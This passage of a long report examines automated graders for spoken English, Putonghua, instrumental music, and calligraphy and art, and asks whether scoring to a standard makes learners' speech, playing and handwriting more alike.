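There is much less evidence of a lasting change in how people speak or write. Candidates quickly dropped one template for another, which suggests that they had learned a script for the exam. The people who changed their style between IELTS and PTE also seem to have been adapting to each test rather than learning a new way of using English. None of these studies recorded candidates at work or university months later. Practising unbroken speech with an app every day for a year might form a lasting habit, but memorising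 a few sentences the week before the test probably won't.

### Templates in tests marked by people

Automated grading didn't create the demand for templates. Hughes and Clesham say that people share them online for every high-stakes English test with an essay task, and the "burgeoning epoch" template appears on sites that prepare candidates for several tests. IELTS candidates have the same basic reason to use one, because a memorised paragraph contains fewer mistakes than one written under pressure.

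Human markers may also be worse than software at noticing that thousands of candidates have written the same thing, because each marker reads only a tiny share of the responses, while software can search them all for repeated text. Samant and colleagues found that a marker who sees a template for the first time often gives the candidate the benefit of the doubt, and recognises the template only after reading other, nearly identical answers.

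An IELTS examiner can also follow a candidate's prepared answer with an unexpected question. Most of the candidates Zou and colleagues interviewed preferred the IELTS speaking test because they thought it put more emphasis on communication between people. One disagreed, and worried that accent or appearance could influence an examiner.

Private templates are hard for both people and software to detect. TOEFL Resources' *On topic templates other delights*, a post by a test-preparation blogger in Korea, describes expensive tutors who write a handful of templates for each student and spend weeks teaching the student to use them. These templates never appear online, and no other candidate uses them, so a search for repeated text is unlikely to find them. They also suit students who know enough English to fill the gaps with whole clauses, which makes the templates harder to spot.

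The blogger wonders whether detectors mainly catch people who can't afford better coaching. If so, public templates would gradually disappear from the exam while private ones remained. Candidates' essays would look more varied, but some of that variety would come from their tutors.

### What a grader does with an accent

Pearson says in *How does PTE Academic mark different accents?* that it trained its scoring software on speakers of more than 90 languages from over 126 countries. It says the software scores how clear and intelligible a speaker is, whatever the accent, and marks everyone with equal accuracy, but it gives no figures to support this.

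Training on many accents should help, because it changes which pronunciations the network recognizes as a given sound. Many Irish speakers, for example, pronounce the "th" in "think" almost like a "t". If the training recordings include enough of them, the network might raise the probability of "th" for that sound from 0.1 to 0.6, and the GOP score would go from −2.3 to −0.5. But the grader also becomes less able to detect a learner who can't tell the two sounds apart, and that confusion may or may not matter to listeners.

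As with essays, more varied examples can't remove a prejudice that the human raters share. The final formula could reproduce it through pace or rhythm.

Developers can also adjust the standard for each group. *A Survey of Automated Presentation Coaching* (2026) describes systems that use small sets of human ratings to set a separate mispronunciation cut-off for each first language. This can reduce errors for every group, but two people who make the same sound could get different verdicts.

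Evidence on fairness in speech grading is thin. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* compared its automated score with human fluency ratings within each language group. The correlation was 0.94 for the Thai group and only 0.40 for the Taiwanese group. But each group had only 4 to 20 speakers, and the 95% confidence interval for the Taiwanese figure ran from −0.16 to 0.85. The researchers rightly concluded that they could not tell whether the score worked better for some groups.

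Even a much larger study of this kind could miss an unfair penalty. If an automated grader took five points off every Taiwanese speaker, it would still rank them in the same order, and the correlation between its scores and human scores within that group would not change. Researchers also need to compare the average machine and human scores for each group, ideally with raters from several countries.

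Candidates have mixed views of AI marking. *Test Taker Perspectives* (Barrow, 2025), a Pearson survey of 663 people who had taken both PTE and IELTS, found that 77% agreed that tests marked by AI are fair, reliable and trustworthy. In follow-up interviews, some said they would still prefer a person to judge speaking, and one thought a person would cope better with accents. Pearson, however, promises that no human ever scores pronunciation.

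### Are learners moving towards one accent?

Some candidates try to change their accent to get a higher score from the software. One woman interviewed by Richardson and colleagues used an app to practise sounding like a native speaker because she believed a British accent would score better, and she also wondered about speech therapy. Hughes and Clesham confirm that other candidates imitate a British accent, and attribute this to bad advice based on wrong assumptions about the software.

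If Pearson is right, these candidates are moving towards a single accent because of a false belief about the grader, and better information could stop it. Zou and colleagues recommend that Pearson make its scoring more transparent to candidates. Candidates might then stop imitating British speakers, but coaches could also learn more precisely which features to train.

Nobody has shown that candidates' accents have become more alike. Imitating an accent is difficult, and a few interviews can't show how many people try it or succeed. Pausing is easier to change, and candidates who try to eliminate pauses all move towards the same limit. If Pearson has kept recordings from different years, it could measure how much accents and pausing varied in each year, and compare the results with recordings from a test that people mark.

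### A test whose aim is a standard pronunciation

Three government bodies established China's Putonghua Proficiency Test in October 1994 to assess how proficient candidates are in Putonghua, the standard form of Mandarin, and how closely their speech follows that standard, according to Hong Kong Metropolitan University's *普通话水平测试(PSC)*. Taking marks off for a regional pronunciation is therefore legitimate in this test, but in PTE it would be a flaw in the grading if listeners could understand the speaker easily.

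The university's version has five parts:

| Task | Time limit | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Read 100 single syllables | 3.5 minutes | 10 |
| Read words totalling 100 syllables | 2.5 minutes | 20 |
| Choose standard words, measure words and grammar | 3 minutes | 10 |
| Read a 400-syllable passage | 4 minutes | 30 |
| Talk about a set topic | 3 minutes | 30 |

The score places the candidate in one of three levels, each divided into an upper grade, A, and a lower grade, B. Level 1-A is the highest and 3-B the lowest.

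In Hong Kong, the university's examiners test candidates face to face. On the mainland, computer-assisted testing has become the main method since the authorities issued trial rules for it in 2008, according to *教育部语用司负责人就《普通话水平测试规程》答记者问* (2023), from China's Ministry of Education. In 2021, the computer test in the city of Shantou had four tasks, ending with three minutes of free speech, according to the local government's notice to candidates, *2021年汕头市普通话水平测试考生须知*.

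In a "computer-assisted" test, a machine may mark only some of the tasks. Reading aloud is the easiest to automate because the expected sounds are known in advance. iFLYTEK's *Pronunciation Assessment (streaming version) API documentation* describes a general-purpose product from a Chinese speech-technology company. It scores Mandarin syllables, words, sentences and passages read aloud, but offers free-response tasks only in English. This isn't the official test's software, so it doesn't show how the official marking is divided. But it suggests that human examiners would be hardest to replace for free speech in Mandarin.

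Song (2024), in *Computer-Aided Putonghua Test*, argues that the official software is poor at scoring intonation and the blending of neighbouring sounds in connected speech. Song also reports that some candidates read from their phones during the free-speech task because no examiner is sitting opposite them. The paper contains no measurements of either problem. If the criticism of the scoring is correct, a candidate who pronounces each syllable carefully could get a higher mark than one who speaks more naturally, which would make the machine's standard narrower than the official one.

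### Who has to take it

Many professions require the test. Graduates of mainland teacher-training universities need a satisfactory result before they can teach, according to the Education University of Hong Kong's *第五十屆普通話水平測試簡介* (2021). Beijing Normal University's *关于2020～2021学年第二学期普通话水平培训测试报名的通知* (2021) says graduating students needed at least level 2-B to apply for a teaching qualification. University students make up about 80% of candidates, according to *《普通话水平测试实施纲要(2021年版)》语言学解读*, a commentary on the test's revised outline.

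As with the pianists who faced a pass mark, future teachers would probably cluster just above 2-B rather than all learn to speak perfect Putonghua. Those already sure of reaching that level can keep some traces of a regional accent without penalty.

### Has the test changed how China speaks?

About 80.7% of China's population spoke Putonghua in 2020, up from about 53% in 2000, according to Xinhua's *China sees rising number of Mandarin speakers* (2021). An education official attributed the increase partly to better training and testing.

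The test can't have caused most of this directly, since its candidates are mainly university students who have already spent years in school. Children learn Putonghua in class and hear it on television, and people who move to another region need a common language. Xinhua's *85% of China's population to speak Mandarin by 2025* (2021) reports a government circular that stressed the fundamental role of schools. The test may have more influence through the teachers it certifies. If it makes them speak more standard Putonghua, their pupils will hear that for years, so the test's effect is hard to separate from that of schooling.

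These figures also don't measure the loss of regional speech. Someone who speaks Cantonese at home and learns Putonghua at school adds to the national total without giving anything up. A family whose children no longer learn Cantonese has lost a language, along with songs and stories that depend on it. Both cases look the same in a count of Putonghua speakers.

Software's share of the change is even harder to identify. Human examiners were already applying the same standard before 2008, so any effect of automation would have to come from stricter or more consistent scoring, from testing more people, or from practice with similar software. According to Song, universities and testing centres adopted computers gradually, so researchers might be able to compare recordings of trainee teachers from places that switched early and places that switched late, to see whether regional features disappeared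 faster where computers were introduced first. They would need to include recordings of ordinary conversation, because a teacher can pass the test in careful Putonghua and still speak something else at home.

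## What do automated music graders measure, and does it change how students play?

Most automated music graders check whether a student plays the right notes at the right time. Many leave tone, loudness and phrasing out of the score, and they can mark a student down for swinging the rhythm or tuning a note to fit a chord. Practising with them seems to improve technique, at least in the short term. None of the studies below measured whether students who use them come to sound more alike.

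### From a recording to a score

The program first detects onsets, the moments when notes begin. This is fairly easy for a guitar, piano or drum, but harder for a voice, which can slide from one note into the next. Eremenko, Morsi and colleagues, in *Performance Assessment Technologies for the Support of Musical Instrument Learning*, cite a 2013 method that was more than 80% accurate for cello and violin but less than 70% for singing.

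Next, the program estimates the pitch of each note from how many times per second the sound wave repeats. Differences in pitch are usually given in cents, with 100 cents to a semitone:

difference in cents = 1200 × log₂(frequency played / frequency expected)

If the score calls for an A at 440 hertz and the student plays 446, the note is 23 cents sharp.

The program then has to match the played notes to the written ones. If the student is following a metronome or a recorded accompaniment, it can use the time at which each note was played. Otherwise, developers often use dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes the recording's timeline until it fits the score as closely as possible.

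The simplest scoring rule counts a note as correct if its pitch and timing fall within a set tolerance, and the score is the percentage of correct notes. *A Survey on 30+ Years of Automatic Singing Assessment* (Dos Santos and Masiero, 2026) describes a web application called Cantus that gives singers full marks if they are within a third of a semitone, or 33 cents, so the sharp A would pass. *The Potential for Sight-Singing Evaluation with SoundCheck* describes another product that reports separate percentages for length, pitch and rhythm.

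Developers can also train a network on teachers' ratings. Huang, Hung and colleagues (2020), in *Score-informed Networks for Music Performance Assessment*, used about 5,600 recordings of saxophonists, clarinettists and flautists auditioning for Florida's all-state school bands. An expert rated each one for musicality, note accuracy and rhythmic accuracy. One of the networks turned the student's pitch curve and the written score each into a list of numbers, and predicted a higher rating the more similar the lists were. This is close to distance-to-standard scoring, with the written score as the standard, although the network learned from the ratings which departures from the score matter.

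Networks that used the written score generally predicted the ratings better than one that had only the recording. But none of them had information about loudness or tone colour, so they had to predict musicality from pitch and timing. Accuracy then serves as a proxy for musicality, as good grammar does for reasoning in essays. The networks would probably overrate a student who played every note correctly but without expression.

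### One étude, seventeen ways

The clearest test of what a music grader rewards is an old one. Long (2011), in *The Effectiveness of the SmartMusic® Assessment Tool for Evaluating Trombone Student Performance*, examined a practice program that was popular with American school bands. Long recorded the same trombone étude 17 times, first as written and then with one deliberate change each time. These are 13 of the results:

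| How Long performed the étude | SmartMusic's score |
|---|---|
| As written | 100% |
| Sliding between all the notes | 100% |
| Every note as short as possible | 100% |
| Long notes split into repeated eighth notes | 100% |
| Poor tone | 100% |
| Very loud | 100% |
| With vibrato, accents and contrasts in loudness | 100% |
| Each note bent sharp or flat after a correct start | 97% |
| Tuning slide pulled out, making the notes flat | 93% |
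| Sung instead of played | 93% |
| With jazz swing | 83% |
| Consistently late | 14% |
| An octave higher | 0% |

The percentages fit an étude of 29 notes, each worth about 3.4%. If so, SmartMusic marked five notes wrong when Long played with swing, and all but four wrong when Long played late. It gave no partial credit, so a note slightly outside the tolerance counted the same as a completely wrong one.

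Long argues that a teacher would have penalized the sliding and poor tone more, and the lateness and wrong octave less. That seems likely, although no teacher graded these recordings. Long was the only player and made one recording of each version. But changing one feature at a time is a sound method, and results as far apart as 100% and 0% are hard to attribute to chance.

In *Evaluation of Music Performance*, Shih (2018) had four human judges rate 34 performances that SmartMusic also scored, and concluded that the program's reliability was below an acceptable level. This may be partly because SmartMusic marks each note as either right or wrong, with no partial credit.

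Long's results suggest that SmartMusic would have put little direct pressure on most aspects of style. Expressive playing scored the same as plain playing, so students could differ freely in tone, loudness and articulation. These could still suffer if students practised them less.

Timing was different because students had to stay within the tolerance. As with the pianists who faced a pass mark, only players outside the tolerance would have a reason to change, and they would gain by moving just inside it. This is a problem for styles in which musicians deliberately play well behind the beat.

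### What the product measures now

SmartMusic is now called MakeMusic Cloud, and some of Long's results are out of date. According to MakeMusic's *Understanding Visual Assessment*, the octave no longer matters, so the performance that got 0% would now get credit for its pitches. The program also reports when it detects too little of a correct note, so very short notes might now lose marks. Notes turn green if they are correct, red if the pitch is wrong, and yellow if the pitch is right but the timing is early or late.

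MakeMusic says the program gives feedback on pitch, rhythm and duration. That list leaves out tone, loudness and phrasing. Teachers can choose one of four tolerances, from easy to strict. A stricter setting would make more players adjust their timing and would leave less room for differences between them.

Users can also turn on swing, in which a player lengthens the first of each pair of eighth notes and shortens the second. SmartMusic's *Swing Assessment Playback* (2018) lists four options: light (75%), standard (100%), heavy (125%) and dotted (150%). MakeMusic's *Assessing swing* says that students must perform the selected percentage for their notes to count as correct. With swing on, Long's swing version would no longer lose marks simply for swinging, but a jazz player who swings more heavily in one phrase than in the next might still lose some, depending on the tolerance.

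How much this matters to students depends on the teacher. The program's percentage can go straight into the gradebook, but teachers can also listen to the recording and change the grade, as MakeMusic explains. A student whose teacher does this has less reason to try to raise the percentage.

### Do students play better?

A 2008 experiment suggests that SmartMusic can help with technique. The researcher paired 46 high school band students and randomly assigned one student from each pair to use the program. All the students had five 15-minute lessons from a teacher over about three weeks. Three independent judges then scored recordings of a technical étude and a lyrical one for technical and artistic qualities. The SmartMusic group did significantly better on the technical étude, but the difference on the lyrical étude was not statistically significant.

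People judged the playing, so this gain wasn't just from students learning how to get higher scores from the software. The judges' overall scores included artistry, so the experiment measured expression to some extent. It didn't find that SmartMusic harmed expressive playing, but 75 minutes of lessons is too short to show whether a student's style would change.

Experiments with singers have had similar results for pitch. In one that dos Santos and Masiero describe, people who could see their pitch on a screen sang more accurately afterwards, while a group without this feedback did not measurably improve. Dos Santos and Masiero list the failure to capture artistic expression among the field's main gaps.

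A Turkish study used a broader measure, but tested an accompaniment app instead of a grader. In *The impact of technology integration in flute pedagogy on student performance levels*, Özgün and Şenol Sakin (2026) had ten university flute students learn one movement with an app called Tomplay and another without it, spending five weeks on each. Experts rated video recordings on 13 criteria, including style, ornaments and expression. The accompanied performances averaged 37.87 points out of 52, and the unaccompanied ones averaged 32.13.

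The study reports only total scores, so the gain could have come from steadier rhythm, better expression or both. The experts also knew which performances had accompaniment, and a flute may simply sound better with a piano. In interviews, six students said the app helped their musicality, but eight said a live accompanist allowed better interpretation. One student complained of not knowing how long to hold a fermata, a pause whose length the player normally decides. Another said that with an app, "you focus entirely on playing the notes correctly".

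An app can impose a standard without giving a score. If every student practises with the same recorded accompaniment, they all have to pause for the same length of time.

### When the piano is the wrong standard

A grader that expects the pitches of a piano can be wrong even about Western music. Long points out that a trombonist playing the third of a major chord should lower it slightly so that the chord sounds in tune. A pure major third is 386 cents above the root, while a piano's is 400. A grader with a tolerance of 33 cents would accept both, but one with a tolerance of 10 cents would reject the pure third, even though it sounds better.

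Widening the tolerance does not work for all music. Theorists of Turkish makam, a system of melodic modes, divide a whole tone into nine steps of about 23 cents. Some correct notes lie nearly halfway between two piano keys, so a grader with a 33-cent tolerance would reject them. That tolerance is also too wide to tell neighbouring steps apart.

In other traditions, a note may not have a single pitch. Carnatic music, the classical music of South India, is full of ornaments called gamakas. In one of the most typical, the player shakes the string, and the pitch can move by more than three semitones, according to *Non-uniform time-scaling of Carnatic music transients* (2017). A grader designed for one steady pitch per note could report several wrong notes, or average the movement into a pitch the musician never intended. A student could easily raise the score by leaving out the ornament.

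An automated grader may also have no written score to compare the performance with. Indian classical musicians learn mainly by listening to and imitating a teacher, and the lack of sheet music makes it hard to adapt tools designed for the piano, as Kumar, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automatic Detection and Analysis of Singing Mistakes for Music Pedagogy*.

### Using a teacher as the standard

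Kumar and colleagues built a mistake detector for beginners in Indian classical singing that compares each student with a recording of the student's own teacher. While singing, the student hears the teacher's voice, shifted to a comfortable pitch, along with a drone and drums. The program then converts both voices to the same scale:

relative pitch = log₂(pitch sung / singer's tonic), ignoring whole octaves

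The tonic is the singer's home note. Suppose the teacher's tonic is 150 hertz and the teacher sings a note at 225 hertz. The note's relative pitch is log₂(225/150), or 0.585 of an octave above the tonic. A student whose tonic is 200 hertz should sing that note at 300 hertz. If the student sings 302 hertz instead, the relative pitch is 0.595, about 12 cents too high.

The simplest version of the detector flags a mistake whenever the gap is larger than a fixed threshold. The researchers also trained neural networks on about 500 student recordings in which two teachers had marked their own students' mistakes, and the networks did better than the fixed threshold. The teachers often ignored small differences in ornament to avoid overloading beginners. Unlike a fixed threshold, a network can learn to ignore them too.

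This definition of a correct performance suits beginners, who are supposed to copy their teacher. The researchers say their recordings don't cover improvisation or concert performance, where an exact copy would be a poor result. They also didn't expect the two teachers to agree on what counts as a mistake. Such software could help preserve the differences between teachers if every teacher supplied the recordings for their own students, but it could reduce those differences, as a national exam book can, if a company sold one famous singer's recordings to everyone.

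One step in the method could make the teachers' marking more uniform too. The researchers trained early networks on the teachers' marks, then asked each teacher to recheck any mark that differed from the network's, and did this twice. The rechecking probably removed some careless errors, but a teacher might also have given up an unusual judgment because it didn't match the network's.

An automated grader can use a looser standard than a fixed melody. *Computational Raga Recognition* (2026) tests whether a performance follows a raga, a melodic framework with its own characteristic notes and phrases. The program checks which notes the musician rests on, which typical phrases occur and how the melody rises and falls. Recordings of the raga Yaman scored 84% for Yaman, 65% for the similar raga Shuddha Kalyan and 0% for Marwa.

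The program identifies ragas and doesn't grade students, but a grader built this way could give two quite different improvisations the same high mark. It might still favour predictable ones, since a student could raise the score by using more of the most typical phrases. The resting notes varied more between the Yaman recordings than the typical phrases did, so a grader that required the usual resting notes could mark down good musicians.

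### Would grading expression help?

Researchers are trying to assess more than pitch and rhythm. In *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Music Education*, Yu, Zhao and Yang (2026) review work on expressive qualities. *Profy* (2026), a paper on piano practice, describes a system that answers questions about a recording with the kind of advice a coach might give.

Better measurement of expression would fix the most obvious weakness in Long's results, but it could also constrain students' expression, which SmartMusic left free. *Profy* cites research in which live displays of timing and loudness helped learners reproduce expressive details. Copying another pianist's phrasing is a useful skill, but an app that scored everyone on how closely they matched one pianist's phrasing would give them a reason to phrase alike, which SmartMusic never did.

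A grader trained on listeners' ratings would not have to compare students with a single model performance, but it could favor the tastes listeners share. *RenCon 2025* (2026) reports on a contest for software that turns written music into expressive performances. Audiences tended to rate performances with a wider range of loudness higher, while the range of tempo mattered less. A grader trained on such ratings might encourage students to exaggerate contrasts in loudness. The contest had few entries and no human players, so the pattern may not apply to students.

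### Grading what students write about music

Music students also write analyses, which an LLM can grade much as it grades essays. Lin, Jin and Min (2026), in *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring*, collected 300 answers from students at a Chinese university about the harmony and form of a movement from a Mozart piano sonata. Three teachers marked each answer from 4 to 20, and the researchers compared their average with scores from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, under three sets of instructions:

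| What the model did | Agreement with teachers (kappa) | Average difference from teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Saw scored examples and reasoned before scoring | 0.66 | −1.7 |
| Looked up reference material on music | 0.53 | +1.8 |
| Scored each answer five times and combined the results | 0.54 | −0.1 |

Changing the instructions shifted the average score by as much as 3.5 points. Each method gave nearly the same scores when the researchers repeated it, so the differences weren't random. The third method matched the teachers' average almost exactly, but only because scores that were too high cancelled out scores that were too low.

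All three methods agreed least with the teachers on the use of technical terms. The researchers suspect that the model with reference material gave credit for mentioning a relevant concept even when the student hadn't applied it properly. If so, students could gain marks just by mentioning terms, much as some candidates put rare words into essays. The study covers one task and an old model, and it didn't test whether an unusual but defensible analysis got a fair mark. That test would be the most relevant to variety, because musicians can reasonably disagree about how a piece is put together.

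### How to test for a loss of variety

The studies of learning measured whether students improved, but not whether their playing became more alike. It could become much more alike, because two accurate performances of the same score can sound very different. A written score usually specifies loudness only vaguely and tempo almost as a suggestion, as Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2019) point out in *Music Performance Analysis*.

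Researchers could randomly assign piano teachers, rather than individual students, to two groups, since students of the same teacher already share habits. Students in one group would practise with a grading app for a year, and the others would practise the same pieces for the same amount of time without its grades. At the start and end of the year, every student would play one piece from the app and one that isn't in it, first for a grade and then however they liked. The second piece and the ungraded performances would show whether any change carried over to other music and to playing that isn't graded.

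Digital pianos would make the measurements easier, because they record when and how hard the player strikes each key. The *RenCon 2025* contest organisers used software to match this data to the score and calculate tempo, loudness, timing and articulation. They had to leave out the one entry that came as audio, because converting the recording to notes distorted the tempo.

The researchers could then measure variety as the average difference between all pairs of players:

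D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ d(i, j)

Here n is the number of players, and d(i, j) is the average gap between the tempos of players i and j, bar by bar. If D fell further in the group with the grader than in the group without it, the grader would have made the students' tempos more alike. The same calculation works for loudness and articulation, which a grader like MakeMusic Cloud doesn't score. If those converged too, the grader would also have affected parts of students' playing that it doesn't measure.

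But learners' stumbles also make tempos vary, so a fall in D might only mean that they hesitate less. The researchers would need to leave out bars with wrong notes or obvious hesitations, or study players who can already manage the notes. They would also need to test whether listeners can hear the differences, because Lerch and colleagues warn that a measurable difference in timing isn't necessarily audible. They could also train a program to recognise each student by playing style, as researchers have done with professional performers. If students were becoming more alike, the program should identify them less accurately.

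The Florida auditions would allow an easier but weaker test. Everyone who plays the same instrument performs the same étude in a given year, so researchers could ask candidates whether they practised with a grader and compare how much the performances vary within each group. But students who choose to use a grader may already differ from the rest.

For Indian singing, researchers would need to study students of several teachers and calculate D both within each teacher's group and between the groups. If all the students switched to one singer's recordings, the differences between the groups might disappear even though students of the same teacher differed as much as before.

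## Can a machine grade calligraphy and pictures without favouring one style?

A grader that compares handwriting with a reference sample favours the style of that sample by design. One trained on experts' marks can accept several styles, but only if those experts do. For pictures, a study of student art in Kazakhstan found that a network's scores agreed moderately with instructors' scores for technique and hardly at all for creativity. Its data don't support the further claim that the network undervalued non-standard cultural expression.

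### Measuring the distance from a model character

In *Intelligent Evaluation of Chinese Hard-Pen Calligraphy Using a Siamese Transformer Network*, Yan, Lan and colleagues (2024) built a grader for Chinese characters written with a pen. They asked 100 people to write the same six characters and photographed the 600 results. They then added copies with visual noise to bring the total to 4,800 images. The copies may help a network handle poor photographs, but they contain no new handwriting.

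The program identifies which character the person wrote and looks up a standard sample of it. It passes both images through two identical copies of a neural network, which is why engineers call the design "Siamese". Each copy turns its image into a grid of numbers, and the program subtracts one grid from the other:

D = |F(x) − F(r)|

F is the network, x is the writer's character and r is the reference. The last part of the program converts D into a similarity score from 0 to 1. If the two images are identical, D is zero and the score should be 1.

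Yan and colleagues also asked ten people to score how closely 120 of the characters resembled the standard, not how beautiful or legible they were. The program's scores correlated with theirs at 0.68 and differed from them by 0.076 on average. The program therefore measures likeness fairly well, but these results don't show whether likeness is a good proxy for quality. The 120 characters came from the same collection as the training images, and Yan and colleagues don't say whether the network had already seen them.

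When a machine grades calligraphy by how close it is to a reference, someone who writes more gracefully than the reference can't score higher than someone who copies it exactly. The same kind of scoring made the three pianists play more alike.

How strongly the grading pulls writers toward the standard depends on which differences the network detects. One volunteer wrote a character with much the same structure as the standard but slightly different strokes. Three versions of the network scored it 0.354, 0.714 and 1. Varying the strokes in this way would therefore lose a writer most of the marks under one version and none under another.

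Yan and colleagues argue that a pen leaves less room for expressive strokes than a brush, so structure should count for more. That is reasonable for everyday handwriting, which mainly needs to be readable.

### Learning from experts' marks

Brushwork gives the writer more freedom, and a grader can learn to score it without a reference image. For *A ResNet-Based Deep Learning Model for Automated Scoring*, Lin and Chou (2026) collected 2,000 samples of brush calligraphy by elementary school pupils in Taiwan. Three experienced calligraphy teachers scored each sample, and the researchers trained a network called ResNet-34 to predict the average of the three scores.

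Suppose the horizontal stroke in a reference character rises by 5 degrees. A Siamese network, which grades by distance from the reference, would take off the same marks for a slope of 1 degree as for a slope of 9. If experts gave the 1-degree stroke 70, the reference stroke 85 and the 9-degree stroke 90, a network trained on their scores could learn to rank the steepest stroke highest. But if the experts had all learned from the reference and marked down anything else, the network would learn to mark it down too.

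Lin and Chou's experts probably leaned towards one tradition. The researchers based their criteria on established theories of calligraphy, particularly the way the Tang dynasty master Ouyang Xun structured characters. A pupil trained in another master's style might lose marks for proportions that are correct in that style, though the study didn't test this.

Its accuracy is also uncertain. The abstract reports a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.898, but the results section gives about 0.75. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of test samples, so the network may have scored some of the writing it had trained on. Lin and Chou also removed visually ambiguous and low-quality samples from the training data. This makes training more stable, but if some of the ambiguous samples were unusual rather than bad, the network had fewer chances to learn to tell unusual writing from bad writing.

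A competition at a Chinese computing conference used a more careful design. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of CCL25-Eval Task 11*, gave teams 1,500 characters handwritten by trainee teachers and kept back 300 for testing. Professional calligraphy teachers had sorted all of them into excellent, average and unqualified, with equal numbers in each grade. The best team got an F1 score of 90.5%, compared with about 33% for guessing. F1 combines the share of a program's "excellent" grades that are right with the share of excellent characters it finds, and does the same for the other grades.

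The organisers said they were judging handwriting technique, not "calligraphy creation". An excellent character needed stable balance, good proportions and strokes that varied in pressure. But one of the teachers' sample comments praised an excellent character for its "distinctive artistic individuality". Human experts can apparently reward some individuality within a strict standard. A network trained on their grades might learn to do the same, although nobody tested whether the winning program had.

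These graders depend heavily on their raters, as another team found. Zheng, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 11*, added 1,000 handwriting images that other people had scored for an older project. Although more data usually helps, the F1 score fell from 0.76 to 0.61. The team suspected that the older scores reflected different criteria. But they had to convert those scores into three grades and chose the cut-offs themselves, so the added images may have taught the network to be too strict or too lenient even if both groups of raters had similar tastes.

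### Neat handwriting or art?

People in China disagree about what good calligraphy is, so a developer of grading software has to take a side. The disagreement became public after Tian Yingzhang, perhaps the country's best-known calligrapher, died in September 2024. Millions of people had learned from his workbooks, in which a given character always looks the same, down to the stroke. His fans called him a master. Many professionals thought he was a good teacher of handwriting but not a great artist, according to Sixth Tone's *In China, a Debate Over What Makes Calligraphy 'Good'* (2024), an opinion article.

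Tian's style also goes back to Ouyang Xun, but the article describes it as a tamer version without the original's energy. Anyone building a grader around "the style of Ouyang Xun" would therefore still have to choose between Ouyang's own calligraphy and Tian's modern version.

The Chinese word for calligraphy, *shufa*, covers both neat handwriting and an art in which viewers follow the movement of the brush as if tracing the writer's mind. Long before machine grading, a neat, pleasant hand helped scholars who wanted a government career in the imperial examinations, and printed books made uniform characters more familiar. By the late imperial period, officials wrote in a stiff "style of offices and bureaus" that was almost indistinguishable from type. From the 17th century, some calligraphers rebelled and tried to revive personal expression. Much of the public still dismisses such work as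 *choushu*, or "ugly writing".

Each side has a point. Clear, regular handwriting is a real achievement for most people, but professionals who have written with a brush since childhood find standard characters easy to write and hard to unlearn. A grader that used Tian's workbook as its reference would help beginners, but it would mark professionals down for departures from the standard that took them years to develop.

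Averaging the two camps' scores wouldn't solve this. If teachers of neat handwriting gave a regular character 90 and an expressive one 50, and artists did the reverse, both characters would average 70, the same as a mediocre character that everyone scored at 70.

A 2025 national handwriting contest from China's Ministry of Education avoided favouring one style by setting separate rules for pen and chalk entries and for brush entries. Pen and chalk entries had to use standard characters in regular or running script, with correctly shaped strokes. Brush entries could use any script, and traditional characters where the artistic expression called for them, but they could not be copies of model works. A grader that scores entries by how closely they match a famous model would give its highest scores to the copies this rule excludes.

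### Can a general-purpose model judge brushwork?

A multimodal LLM, which can read images as well as text, doesn't need a reference character or scored examples. *Local Brushstroke Quality Assessment via Vision-Language Feedback* (Mitamura and Kataoka, 2026) tested three of these models on 45 pairs of before-and-after images from a school festival in Japan. For three marked strokes in each pair, the models and three calligraphers with at least ten years' practice judged which version showed better technique and by how much.

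The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two judges put everything in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. GPT-4o scored 0.09, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.05 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.03, none of which differs significantly from zero. With written guidelines and examples of experts' evaluations, Claude scored 0.12 on a smaller set of 30 strokes, which could also have been due to chance.

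All three models made their largest errors on the hook, which requires the writer to stop the brush firmly, then lift it while releasing the pressure. A photograph shows only the mark this movement leaves. This limitation matters more for calligraphy as an art than for neat handwriting, because people who admire calligraphy care about how the brush moved. Video might help, and models newer than these, which date from 2024 and 2025, may be able to infer more from a photograph.

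Such weak agreement makes it hard to tell which style the models score higher. A pupil who tried to raise their score would get nearly random feedback, which could discourage practice but probably wouldn't make everyone's brushwork alike.

### Student art in Kazakhstan

Drawings and digital art usually have no reference image at all. Kystaubayeva, Mailybaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Art Teacher Education*, trained a small network on 300 digital artworks by earlier students at Kazakh universities, which instructors had scored from 1 to 5 on four criteria. It then scored 180 new works by future primary school teachers, and the researchers compared its scores with an instructor's:

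| Criterion | Correlation with instructors | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Composition | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Colour | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Creativity | 0.18 | 1.03 |

The paper calls the agreement on technique strong, but a correlation of 0.43 means that the network's scores account for only about 18% of the variation in the instructors' scores. For creativity the figure is about 3%. A program that ignored the pictures and gave each one the instructors' average creativity score of 3.98 would have come closer to the instructors' scores than the network did. Its average error would have been at most 0.97 points, the standard deviation of the instructors' scores, because the average distance from a mean can't be larger than the standard deviation.

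Instructors also disagree with each other about creativity, which limits how well any program can match them. On 60 of the older works, pairs of instructors reached an average kappa of 0.72 across the four criteria, but the paper doesn't report creativity separately. In a 2025 study of fourth-grade art, GPT-4 agreed with people only slightly less than they agreed with one another. The low agreement on creativity in Kazakhstan may therefore not hold for other programs, especially as this network was small and trained on few examples.

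### Did the network penalise the most original students?

Kystaubayeva and colleagues report that the network increasingly underrated "highly proficient" students, particularly when they departed from standard styles or forms of cultural expression, but the paper's figures don't support this. If it were true, it would be a serious problem for variety, because the most original students would have the most to gain from becoming conventional.

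"Highly proficient" here refers to students who rated their own digital skills highly, which is different from being the best artists. The paper gives creativity scores for the groups with low and high self-ratings, and one can work out the middle group from the overall averages:

| Self-rated digital skills | Students | Instructors' average | Network's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
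| Low | 49 | 3.16 | 3.43 | +0.27 |
| Middle | 61 | 4.31 | 3.61 | −0.70 |
| High | 70 | 4.27 | 3.89 | −0.38 |

The network underrated the middle group the most. The gap for the high group was 0.38 points, although the text of the paper gives it as "over one point". The students' survey was anonymous, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched the answers to individual artworks.

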